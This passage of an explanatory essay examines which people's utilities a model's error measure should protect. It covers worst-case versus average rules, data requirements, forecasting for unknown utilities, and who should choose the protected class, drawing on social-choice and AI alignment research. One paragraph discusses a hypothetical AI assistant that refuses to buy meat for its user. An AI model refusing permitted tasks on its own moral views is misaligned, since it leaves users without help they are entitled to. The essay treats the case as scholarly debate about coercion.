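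Lim and Park propose rules of this type, which average over the data that might arrive and take the worst case separately after each possible result. They argue that an economist may have a good idea of what studies tend to find without having a prior over everything that could explain the findings. For the council, this approach gives the park (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and the library (0 + 0)/2 = 0, so the council plans the park and builds it. But the library's score of 0 combines the second group's loss after a defeat with the first group's loss after a victory, and no group would bear both losses. Each group expects at least 2.5 from the library, so the council gives up the better guarantee to be consistent.

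### Training on the average group and on the worst-off group

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares the rules when people actually disagree, using three small language models trained on two opinion surveys. One survey covers several countries, and the other covers groups within the United States, such as Protestants and people with high incomes. In one task the model gives each answer a probability, and in the other it ranks the answers. Each group's score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the model matches that group's opinions.

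Srewa and colleagues combined the groups' scores into a training reward in three ways: the average, the minimum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far. Under this rule, a group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

In the ranking task with American groups, one model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave these results.

| Training rule | Average score across groups | Worst group's score |
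|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| Adaptive | 0.499 | 0.285 |

Compared with the adaptive rule, training on the minimum raised the worst group's score by 0.009 but lowered the average score by 0.065. The adaptive rule also had a higher average score here than training on the average itself. Across all the tests, the adaptive rule raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with training on the average. But with the smallest model and the American groups, training on the minimum had a higher average in the probability task than the adaptive rule, 0.823 to 0.780.

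In the country survey, the adaptive rule beat the minimum on both the worst group's score and the average, for all three models and both tasks. A perfect optimiser of the worst group's score could not have lost on it, so training on the minimum must have failed to maximise it. One likely reason is that the minimum ignores every other group's score at each step. Another is that the rules combine scores separately for each response, while the reported figure averages each group's scores over all the questions before taking the lowest. These results are therefore evidence about a training method more than about worst-case protection as an aim.

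The small gain of 0.009 also needs caution. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) shows that worst-group gains from rewriting prompts mix real improvement with the effect of picking out the lowest group. In one of its tests, the gain was within the range of chance. In another, a different group became the lowest, so the worst-group figure missed an improvement for Amharic. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that started lowest.

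Sometimes different groups can be given different results. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. For each group, they divided the average rating under the best single lottery over the coffees by the average rating under the lottery the group got, so a higher figure is worse. The worst-off group's figure was 1.28 under a lottery trained on the whole population's preferences and 1.12 when each coffee was equally likely, so the population-wide lottery left some group worse off than random choice would have. When the lottery could differ between groups, the figure fell to 1.08.

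## What a larger set costs and what a smaller one misses

A narrow class of utilities can leave someone with a large error that the distance does not detect. A modeller who is unsure whom to protect might want to include every utility anyone could hold, but protecting more utilities can require a more accurate model and more data.

### More utilities, more expectations to match

Enlarging the protected class never lowers the distance, because the distance is the largest gap between the models for any utility in the class. If the modeller protects only the second of the three people who each value a different outcome, the distance between the two models is 0.04. Adding the third person raises it to 0.06, and adding the first raises it to 0.10. Adding mixtures and opposites of these utilities doesn't raise it further.

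If a distance protects only a few utility functions, it can be zero for a model that is badly wrong. Suppose the outcomes are full, partial and no recovery, and the only protected utility gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. The detailed model's probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the expected utility is 0.65. A coarse model with probabilities 0.65, 0 and 0.35 has the same expected utility, so the distance is zero even though the coarse model gives partial recovery zero probability. For a patient who values partial recovery at 0.8, the expected utility is 0.74 under the detailed model but still 0.65 under the coarse one.

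The distance for a class of k utilities is zero only when the expected values match for all k. With n outcomes, a model has n − 1 free probabilities, because the probabilities add up to one. If every outcome is possible and k is less than n − 1, some wrong models match all the required values. Here there are two free probabilities, so adding the patient with a value of 0.8 rules out every wrong model.

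In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) extend this to infinitely many outcomes. They prove that if weighted sums of functions in the class, plus constants, can approximate every bounded continuous function as closely as desired, then only an exact model has zero distance. Even the small class of functions computed by a neural network with one neuron is enough, because adding them together produces larger networks.

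A class of utilities that can detect every error may still assign a large error a small distance. Suppose the two protected utilities assign partial recovery values of 0.5 and 0.51. Only the exact model has zero distance, but the model that rules out partial recovery has a distance of 0.003. For the patient who values partial recovery at 0.8, the gap is 0.09, thirty times as large.

Zhang and colleagues show that if a utility is a weighted sum of protected ones, its gap is at most the distance multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The patient's utility is 30 times the second protected utility minus 29 times the first, so the limit is 59 × 0.003 ≈ 0.18. If the class instead contained the values 0.5 and 1, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.6, which sum to 1, so the limit would equal the distance, 0.15. Protecting utilities that differ substantially therefore helps, even when similar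 ones could detect the same errors.

### The cost in data

Modellers usually have to estimate expected utilities from records or simulator runs. Suppose there are k utilities, each with a range of at most 1, and N independent records. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that all k averages are within

√(ln(40k) / (2N))

of the true expected values. For three utilities and 1,000 records, this is 0.049. For 3,000 utilities it is 0.076, and about 2.4 times as many records would bring it back to 0.049. Extending a list is therefore cheap.

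Classes defined by a general condition can require far more data. Total variation protects every utility with a range of at most 1, however sharply it changes. Suppose the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as an exact blood pressure. A utility that equals 1 at each recorded value and 0 everywhere else averages 1 in the records, but its true expected value is 0. The total variation distance between the records and the true distribution is therefore 1, the maximum, however many records there are.

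The 1-Wasserstein distance excludes that utility by limiting how steep a utility can be. But Fang, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* that the standard error bound for this distance shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d, the number of quantities describing an outcome, is above 2. At d = 10, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. If the class contains only the losses of feasible decisions, the rate is about N^(−1/2), and halving the error takes about four times as much data.

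The standard rate is slow when d is large because most possible outcomes are then far from any record. A utility that increases with distance from the nearest record meets the slope limit but is much lower on the records than on new cases. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with normally distributed outcomes that typically lie about 1 from the centre. In high dimensions, the records remain at least 1.1 from the true distribution unless their number grows faster than any power of d. A model that memorises the records would still seem perfect when tested against them.

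An infinite class does not always require this much data. Zhang and colleagues prove a rate of N^(−1/2) for maximum mean discrepancy with a bounded kernel, whatever the dimension. Their bounds depend on the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit noise. To calculate it, one gives each record a random sign, finds the function in the class that best matches the signs, and averages the quality of the match over many draws. If the records are far apart, some function with a limited slope can often match a thousand random signs well, which three fixed utilities cannot do.

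| Protected class | Data needed to halve the error when d = 10 |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of utilities | 4 times as much |
| Unit ball of a bounded kernel | 4 times as much |
| Losses of feasible decisions | About 4 times as much |
| Every utility with a slope of at most 1 | 1,024 times as much |
| Every utility with a range of at most 1, continuous outcomes | No amount is enough |

Fang and colleagues call their distance a *targeted integral probability metric*. Suppose a shop orders ten products without knowing the demand for each. The method considers every distribution of demand under which no feasible order has an expected loss more than a set amount above its average loss on recorded demand. It also limits how spread out demand can be. The shop then chooses the order with the lowest worst-case expected loss. Two distributions can differ greatly in ten dimensions, but the difference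 does not matter here if every order has the same expected loss under both.

The guarantee still depends on the number of products, because more products allow more possible orders. But for losses without very heavy tails, the error grows only roughly as the square root of the number of products. The shop cannot narrow the class further by checking only the order it chooses. Fang and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each order separately may fail for the chosen one, because the shop used the same records to choose it. An order whose losses happened to be low in those records is more likely to be chosen.

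Fang and colleagues qualify the comparison with the Wasserstein distance. Other researchers have obtained the faster rate with Wasserstein methods, for example by requiring the set of distributions to include one with the same best decision as the true distribution, instead of the true distribution itself. The factor of 1,024 comes from requiring a guarantee for every utility with a limited slope, and someone who needs only a good decision for one known loss can often avoid it.

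The targeted method also assumes that the loss function is known. If the shop has k candidate loss functions, it can include the loss of every order under each one. The guarantee must then hold for k times as many functions, which adds only a term in ln k, as it does for a list of utilities. The method is therefore practical for a list of disputed utilities, but not for every utility someone might hold.

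A class can also be too small for the decision. Older methods consider all the distributions that match a fixed number of moments, such as the mean and variance of demand. Fang and colleagues point out that these methods may not find the best decision even with unlimited data, because different distributions can share the same moments.

### Preparing for a reward that is still unknown

The size of the class matters in a similar way when a learner has to explore before knowing its goal. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) studies a learner that explores an environment with S states and A actions, in episodes of H steps, without seeing any rewards. The learner is then told the reward for each step, which is between 0 and 1, and must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, without exploring again.

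| Rewards to prepare for | Episodes needed, leading term |
|---|---|
| Every possible reward | S²AH³/ε² |
| A list whose length is polynomial in S, A and H | SAH³/ε² |

These figures omit constants and logarithms. Preparing for every reward adds another factor of S, the number of states. Ridel and Cohen prove that no method can avoid the S² in general when the effects of actions can change from step to step.

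At a single state and action, planning for one reward requires the expected value of what follows, which is one average over the possible next states, while planning for any reward requires the probabilities of all S next states. Estimating the average to within e takes about 1/e² samples, and estimating all the probabilities to within e in total variation takes about S/e², which is where the extra factor of S comes from.

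In practice the saving from a list can be much smaller. Ridel and Cohen's bound for a list has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε, which matters unless ε is very small. Dividing the bound for every reward by their full bound for a list gives a saving of

S / (1 + SHε).

With 100 states and 10 steps, the saving is a factor of 50 at ε = 0.001. There is no saving at ε = 0.1, even though that error is only 1% of the largest possible total reward. A better algorithm might extend the saving to larger errors, since the known lower limit for a list does not include the second term.

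*Value-aware model learning* tries to save data by fitting a model only to what a planner needs. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017. A planner uses a *value function*, which gives the future reward expected from each state. If every state has the same value, any model of the environment gives the right expected value, so learning accurate probabilities wastes data. The true value function is usually unknown during learning, so the method picks the model with the smallest worst-case error in expected value over a class of possible value functions.

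Asadi and colleagues ask what that class should be. Suppose rewards change by at most K_R for each unit of distance between states, and the distribution of next states moves by at most K_T in 1-Wasserstein distance. Let γ be the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward. They prove that, for several common planning methods, the value function's slope is at most

K_R / (1 − γK_T),

provided that γK_T is below 1. If K_R and K_T are both 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 10. The largest gap over all functions with a slope of at most 10 is ten times the 1-Wasserstein distance, so minimising either one selects the same model.

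Asadi and colleagues count this in favour of the Wasserstein distance, because minimising it produces a value-aware model. But it also shows that targeting has no benefit when the class is broad enough. The planner's actual value functions may be a small part of the class, and the proof gives only an upper limit on their slopes. A modeller who knows more about the possible rewards could therefore use a narrower class and might need less data.

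The result also depends on how the modeller measures the distance between states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) lists a badly chosen measure among the modelling choices that can determine whether such methods succeed.

### Forecasts that serve every bounded utility

Protecting more people does not always slow learning. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster who gives a daily probability of rain to someone whose utility is unknown. That person takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right. Their regret is the utility they lose by using these forecasts instead of using the overall frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

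Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method whose expected regret over T days grows as √T for every utility with values between −1 and 1. The usual rate for a single *scoring rule*, a formula for grading forecasts that gives the forecaster no reason to misstate a probability, is also √T.

A good score on one scoring rule does not protect everyone. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower is better. Suppose it rains on 25 of the first 50 days and on none of the next 50. A forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on each of the first 50 days and 0% after that. The forecaster's total Brier score is 13, better than the 18.75 from a constant forecast of 25%.

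A farmer covers the crops whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 55%. Covering them gains 0.45 if it rains and loses 0.55 if it does not. With the constant forecast, the farmer never covers them and loses nothing. With the other forecasts, the farmer covers them on 50 days and loses 2.5 in total. If the pattern repeats, the loss grows in proportion to the number of days.

Serving everyone at the same rate is possible because there are only two outcomes. The gap for any utility is then the error in one probability multiplied by the difference between the utilities of rain and no rain. People differ in the probability at which they change their action. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the worst regret over all bounded utilities is at most twice the worst regret over people with a single such threshold.

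With more outcomes, forecasts can be reliable for each outcome separately and still serve some people badly. Kleinberg and colleagues' limit for K outcomes grows as K√T. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2024) reduces this to √(KT) and proves that no method can have a better rate for every utility.

Their proof needs only one scoring rule, which corresponds to a person who bets on whether each outcome's probability is above or below 1/K. This person has 2^K possible combinations of bets, each with its own payoff under every outcome. One person with many possible actions can therefore need as many accurate expected values as a large group. Once the forecaster has to serve this person, also serving everyone else with a bounded utility does not worsen the rate.

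Until recently, methods that served everyone had higher regret than necessary for people who are easier to serve. If a small change in the forecast makes only a small difference to someone's loss, forecasting the past frequencies gives regret that grows as ln T. Luo and colleagues prove this, but also show that the same method can have regret proportional to T for other utilities. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) find that the earlier universal methods have regret of order √T even for squared error, where ln T is possible. They give the first method that achieves both rates in T, although its regret bounds grow faster with K than necessary.

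The method in *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removes this extra regret. Each day, it gives every past day a random weight and forecasts the weighted outcome frequencies. The forecasts vary less as the number of past days grows. With K outcomes and T days, expected regret is at most 4√(KT) for every bounded utility and, at the same time, at most 2.5β(1 + ln T) for smooth ones, where β limits how sharply the loss curves. For three outcomes, 10,000 days and β = 1, these bounds are about 693 and 26.

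These limits apply to each utility's regret averaged over the forecaster's random choices. In a single run, chance could still favour some people over others. Dewasurendra does not limit the average regret of whoever does worst in each run, though Kleinberg and colleagues do for two outcomes. This matters to a group that will use only one sequence of forecasts, because a different person could do badly in each run even if everyone does well on average.

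The result also doesn't remove the problem of high dimensions, because the limit on average regret per day is proportional to √(K/T), where K is the number of outcomes. Ten quantities with ten levels each give ten billion outcomes. And low regret shows only that the forecasts are nearly as useful as one constant forecast, not that they are close to the true probabilities on each day.

### When the true utility is outside the class

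Suppose the modeller has chosen a class and the true utility v turns out not to be in it. Take any protected utility f and any positive number c, and write v as cf plus a remainder, v − cf. The gap for cf is at most c times the distance. If the remainder is never larger than m in absolute value, its expected value is between −m and m under both models, so its gap is at most 2m. Therefore

|P(v) − Q(v)| ≤ c × d_F(P, Q) + 2 × (the largest value of |v − cf|).

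The modeller can use whichever f and c give the lowest limit. Zhang and colleagues prove a version in which f can also be a weighted sum of protected utilities. Adding a constant to cf does not change its gap, but it can reduce the largest remainder by up to half.

A larger c can make the approximation better, but it also multiplies the distance. Suppose x is a person's wealth, between 0 and 1 in units of $100,000, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the models is 0.01, and the true utility is √x. The slope of √x has no upper limit near zero, so no rescaling brings it into the class.

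To approximate it, we can follow √x where its slope is at most c and replace the steeper part with a straight line of slope c. After adding the best constant, the largest remainder is 1/(8c), so the gap is at most

0.01c + 1/(4c).

The sum of the two parts is smallest at c = 5, where each part is 0.05 and the limit is 0.10. The gap equals this limit if one model leaves everyone with nothing and the other gives everyone $1,000, since the distance is then 0.01 and the gap is √0.01 = 0.10. To halve the limit, the modeller must cut the distance to a quarter of its value.

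In other cases the limit is well above the actual gap. Suppose the class contains every value of partial recovery from 0 to 1, but a patient thinks partial recovery is worse than none and values it at −0.2. The closest protected utility gives it 0. After adding a constant, the remainder is at most 0.1 in size, so the limit for the original coarse model is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. The actual gap is 0.108. The limit is high because it covers the case where the remainder is as high as possible under one model and as low as possible under the other. A modeller who also knows that total variation is 0.10 can use the remainder's range of 0.2 to lower the limit to 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12.

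The bound gives no useful protection to someone whose utility has a sudden threshold. Suppose a patient needs $50,000 for an operation, and having at least that much is worth 1 while having less is worth 0. Every continuous function differs from this utility by at least 0.5 at or just below the threshold, so the second term is at least 1. If one model predicts $50,000 with certainty and the other predicts $49,999 with certainty, the Wasserstein distance between them is only one dollar, but the patient's expected utility differs by 1.

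If the patient's utility instead rises in a straight line from 0 at $49,000 to 1 at $50,000, its slope is 0.001 per dollar and the gap is at most 0.001. A modeller who protects utilities with limited slopes should therefore ask people about thresholds.

### Outcomes that the coarse model merges or omits

The bound above applies to two models with the same outcomes. If a coarse model merges outcomes that someone values differently, no utility on its outcomes can match that person's.

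Suppose a coarse model merges full and partial recovery into "recovered" but is otherwise exact, so its probability of "recovered" is always correct. A patient values full recovery at 1, partial recovery at 0.2 and no recovery at 0. The modeller has to give "recovered" a single value, and the midpoint, 0.6, is wrong by 0.4 for both kinds of recovery.

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | No recovery | True expected utility | Expected utility in the coarse model |
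|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Second treatment | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Choosing by the coarse model leads to the second treatment, and the patient loses 0.31. The distance between the translated detailed model and the coarse model is zero for both treatments, so it cannot be used to detect this loss.

Zennaro and colleagues account for this error with their reward discrepancy. For each available action, they take the 2-Wasserstein distance between the rewards before and after the map changes them, and the discrepancy is the largest of these distances. For the first treatment, the map moves 0.80 of the probability by 0.4, so the distance is √(0.80 × 0.16) ≈ 0.36. For the second it is √(0.85 × 0.16) ≈ 0.37, so the discrepancy is about 0.37. Because the mismatch between the models is zero, each expected utility is wrong by at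 most 0.37, and the chosen treatment's expected utility is at most 0.74 below that of the best treatment.

Dyer and colleagues set their threshold for discarding coarse actions at twice the total error, which is also 0.74 here. They would therefore keep both treatments and compare them in the detailed model. This protects the patient, but the coarse model no longer saves any work.

Running the coarse model more times cannot reduce the reward discrepancy. A better value for "recovered" helps only if the proportion of full recoveries is similar under every treatment. A value of 0.70 would be exact for the first treatment, but it would still make the second look better, with 0.595 against 0.56 for the first.

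The modeller can keep full and partial recovery as separate states, but a more detailed model needs more data. According to the leading terms in Ridel and Cohen's results, splitting every state in two doubles the exploration needed to cover a list of rewards and quadruples the exploration needed to cover every possible reward. Whether the modeller may leave out the patient's utility to avoid collecting that extra data is partly a moral question.

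A coarse model can also leave out outcomes entirely. Arora and colleagues study generative adversarial networks, in which one network imitates data, such as photographs of faces, and a second is trained to tell the imitations from real examples. The protected class is the set of functions that the second network can compute. They prove that if this network has p parameters, it cannot distinguish the full distribution from a suitable set of roughly p/ε² fixed examples by more than ε. The first network can therefore lose most of the variety in the data without the second detecting the loss.

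The same thing can happen with a short list of utilities. By the earlier calculation, a model that only replays the records of 1,000 patients has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.049 of the truth for all three people. Suppose a treatment also has a side effect in one patient in 10,000. The records have about a 90% chance of containing no case of it. In that case, the model's expected utility would be 0.1 too high for someone who values the side effect at −1,000, on a scale where full recovery is worth 1.

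Arora and colleagues point out that giving the second network more real examples does not solve the problem, because the network is still limited by the functions it can compute. Similarly, if none of the three people cares about the side effect, testing the replayed records against a million new patients would only confirm that their three gaps are small. To detect the omission, the modeller has to add a utility that depends on the side effect.

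## Who decides which utilities count

A modeller who leaves out the side effect can still report a correct bound. In the three-person example, dropping the first person's utility lowers the distance from 0.10 to 0.06, and each figure is correct for its class of utilities. The choice between classes can't be settled mathematically, because every proof starts from a given class. More data would improve the estimate of each distance but would not help with this choice.

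### Three choices before the calculation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) examines proposals for AI systems that act on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that society has no single combined view, so the designers of such a system must first choose whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). A modeller makes the same three choices when building a distance from people's utilities.

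Standing determines whose utilities are in the class. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns how to drive from its occupants, who benefit from speed. Almost everyone else benefits from lower energy use, but people outside the car have no standing, so the car may learn to drive fast. One study found that programming alone can change a car's energy efficiency by 13%.

The way utilities are measured determines which function represents each person. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving suggests that she values speed, but she might say on a questionnaire that people should save energy. Suppose the first person's past choices suggest that she cares only about outcome A, but she tells an interviewer that she cares equally about A and B. If her utilities run from 0 to 1 in both cases, her gap is 0.10 based on her choices and 0.06 based on the interview. Using the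 interview lowers the largest gap among the three people to 0.06. Measurement also includes choosing a common unit, for example by the principle of equal say.

These differences can be very large. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people's measured discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes later benefits worth more than earlier ones, to infinity, which makes later benefits worthless. Some of the variation came from what people were asked to value, but much of it seems to have come from how the rates were measured.

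Aggregation is the choice between the largest gap, 0.10, and an average such as 0.067, along with the choice of weights for the average.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave these three choices to the system, because it needs some answer to each before it can begin. Democracies have the same problem. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

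The outcomes are chosen even earlier. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) uses the term *procedural standing* for people's capacity to influence, contest or veto decisions about a system that affects them, including decisions about its categories. The patient whose coarse model merged full and partial recovery needs this standing, because being on the modeller's list does not help her.

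### Adding a second copy of a utility

Suppose a fourth person with the same utility as the first joins the three. The gaps are now 0.10, 0.10, −0.04 and −0.06. The table also shows the two actions' expected utilities in the detailed model.

| | Three people | Four people |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average absolute gap, equal weights | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| Share of that average from the first person's view | 50% | 67% |
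| Lowest expected utility: first action, second action | 0.20, 0.28 | 0.20, 0.28 |
| Average expected utility: first action, second action | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.375, 0.328 |

The copy changes neither the largest gap nor the max-min choice, but it breaks the tie between the averages in favour of the first action.

Under a worst-case rule, a utility counts in full once it is included in the class. The first person's utility alone sets the bound of 0.10, and adding a thousand people with smaller gaps would not lower it. Under an average, a utility's weight matters more than its inclusion, because a utility with a weight of 0.001 adds only a thousandth of its gap.

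If every entry on a list has equal weight, whoever writes the list can increase a view's influence by splitting it into several versions. Ten near-copies of the first person's utility, with one each of the others, would give her view 83% of the weight and raise the average gap to about 0.092. The modeller can prevent this by fixing each view's total weight before splitting it. If her view's total is fixed at one third, two copies get one sixth each and the average gap returns to 0.067. But the modeller then has to decide which utilities are versions of the same view.

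Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that this problem is not limited to equal weights. He considers someone who has no probabilities for the possible states of the world, which here can stand for candidate utilities. He proves that no rule can ignore duplicate states and also meet four other conditions:

- Its rankings are transitive.
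- Adding an option does not change how the others rank.
- Two options are equally good if they differ only by swapping the outcomes of two states, neither of which is more probable than the other.
- An option that is at least as good in every state, and better in one, ranks higher.

The max-min rule is unaffected by duplicates but violates the last condition. For example, it ranks a treatment worth 0.2 and 0.5 under two utilities as equal to one worth 0.2 and 0.9. A refinement breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest values, but Gustafsson points out that this refinement is sensitive to duplicates.

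Whether a rule should ignore duplicates depends on what the utilities represent. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) discusses a theorem by John Milnor that singles out the max-min rule using several axioms, one of which is to ignore repeated states. Maskin thinks this axiom best captures complete ignorance. He also applies results about states to groups by treating each state as a person. For the unconscious patient, listing the same hypothesis twice adds no evidence, so the copy should change nothing. In the hospital, the copy is a second patient, and a rule that ignores her also ignores how many people an error affects.

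Duplicating an option can also change the result, even if each person's weight is fixed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, the usual way of learning a reward from people's comparisons ranks responses by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60% of people prefer response X to response Y, so X ranks first. If a slightly worse paraphrase of Y is added, people prefer Y to X 40% of the time and to the paraphrase every time. Y's score rises to 70% and overtakes X's, which is still 60%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that adding a near-copy of a response should not significantly change the learned reward.

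### Incentives to exaggerate

People who know the rule may have a reason to misreport their utilities. The first person prefers the first action, which gives her 0.50 instead of 0.31, but the max-min rule selects the second. If she halves her reported utilities, her expected utility from the second action appears to be 0.155, which is now the lowest value for either action, so the rule switches to the first. If the rule averages utilities, she should exaggerate instead. Doubling her reported utilities gives the first action an average of 0.50 and the second 0.44.

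Requiring every utility to run from 0 to 1 prevents both tactics, but other lies can still work. The second person could claim to value C as much as B. The averages would then be 0.40 for the first action and 0.43 for the second, so she would get the action that gives her 0.41 instead of 0.30.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for AI systems trained on several people's comparisons. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that two existing methods, one that maximises average utility and one that maximises the lowest individual utility, are not strategyproof. With the first method, a single person can make the result almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

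They also prove that, in the worst case, no strategyproof method for k people can achieve more than 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

Under further assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues can limit the gain from lying by using the median of people's estimated preferences. If three people put weights of 1, 2 and 6 on a feature, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 even if the third person reports 600. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that the usual training method also becomes strategyproof in the limit where people can misreport which response they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Both approaches restrict the influence of strong preferences, so they can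 underweight a patient who really does have much more at stake than the others.

### Who could choose the class

The designer of the model has to choose at least the first version of the class of utilities, and often knows best what people will use the model for. But a designer who wants a coarse model approved can leave out anyone whose utility would count against it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes ways to manipulate whose values count, how they are measured and how they are combined, such as giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions and drawing voting districts to favour one side. Even an honest designer has no special claim to decide for others. Baum's earlier paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Publishing the list of utilities,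 along with the distances that several alternative lists would give, at least makes manipulation easier to detect.

The people a model affects live with its errors, and they may know their own interests best. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects and no one else. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, objects that job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment but should not sit on the selection committee, which owes them fair consideration but not a vote.

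The same distinction applies to a protected class of utilities. Including someone's utility ensures that the modeller considers their interests. Choosing the class is a form of power over everyone in it, and an applicant whose utility is included may have no say in that choice.

Miller thinks the *all-subjected principle* generally gives a better reason for granting someone a vote. It gives a vote to people who must obey a body's binding decisions, because voting gives them some protection against domination. By the same reasoning, patients with no other hospital to go to have a stronger claim to help choose the class of utility functions than patients who can easily leave.

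*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that as a group grows, the preferences all its members share soon shrink to almost nothing. This is a serious objection to basing a system on humanity's shared values. It matters less for testing a coarse model, because the protected class of utilities can include ones that conflict. People only need to agree on whose utilities to include and how much error to accept.

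Experts can find contradictions, missing outcomes and badly designed questions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Kevin Baum, 2025) compares leaving an AI system's values to experts with leaving them to the people affected. Reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer, so experts cannot simply show that their list of utilities is correct. They could defend their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected value across theories, but they would also have to defend that rule.

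Steingrüber and Baum also consider the objection that experts would coerce everyone else. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. It coerces its user only if the user cannot easily buy meat another way, so having several different assistants to choose from reduces the problem. They suggest combining experts with public participation. For the hospital, patients could supply the utilities while specialists look for omissions, such as the rare side effect, which few patients would think to mention.

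A vote gives everyone in the electorate equal power and may produce better answers. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 voters each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter has a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, that the theorem assumes there is a right answer, and that experts voting among themselves could also benefit from it.

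A majority can also vote to exclude a minority's utility. For example, the second and third people could vote to drop the first person's. They would lose no protection themselves, and a modeller who accepts distances up to 0.06 would no longer have to improve the coarse model. A vote on membership therefore needs some limit on whose utilities the majority can exclude.

The fifth candidate is an imaginary parliament. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that someone unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament where each theory is represented by delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. However, the delegates believe that a lottery will choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a small party has something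 to offer when bargaining.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% probability to a theory that counts only human welfare and recommends the pork pie, and 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams and recommends linguine with clams. She gives 10% to a theory that counts all animals and permits only lentil curry, and 20% to one that forbids only the pie. Following the most probable theory gives the pie. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible gives the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

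The parliament protects against both near-copies and fanaticism, because a theory gets no more delegates in total if it is split into ten versions or if it implies that the stakes are enormous. But the parliament can make intransitive choices, and by deciding issues separately it can make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. Considering all of a person's decisions together avoids this but is impractical. There is also no accepted design for a parliament, and Newberry and Ord concede that finding one may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

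In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral considerations from combining the views of a society. The parliament combines moral considerations. It could help a modeller who is 70% sure that only humans count and 30% sure that animals do too. The delegates might agree to include animals' utilities while accepting a larger error for them. But someone must choose the theories and their probabilities before using the parliament, and using it gives the modeller no authority over people who would choose differently.

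### Choosing the first electorate

Before a vote can choose the class of utility functions, someone has to decide who can vote. Deciding that by a second vote would raise the same question about the second electorate, and so on without end. Democratic theorists call the question of who belongs to the electorate the *boundary problem*. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, notes that every idea of democracy refers to a people who govern themselves, but that the classic works contain little discussion of who those people are.

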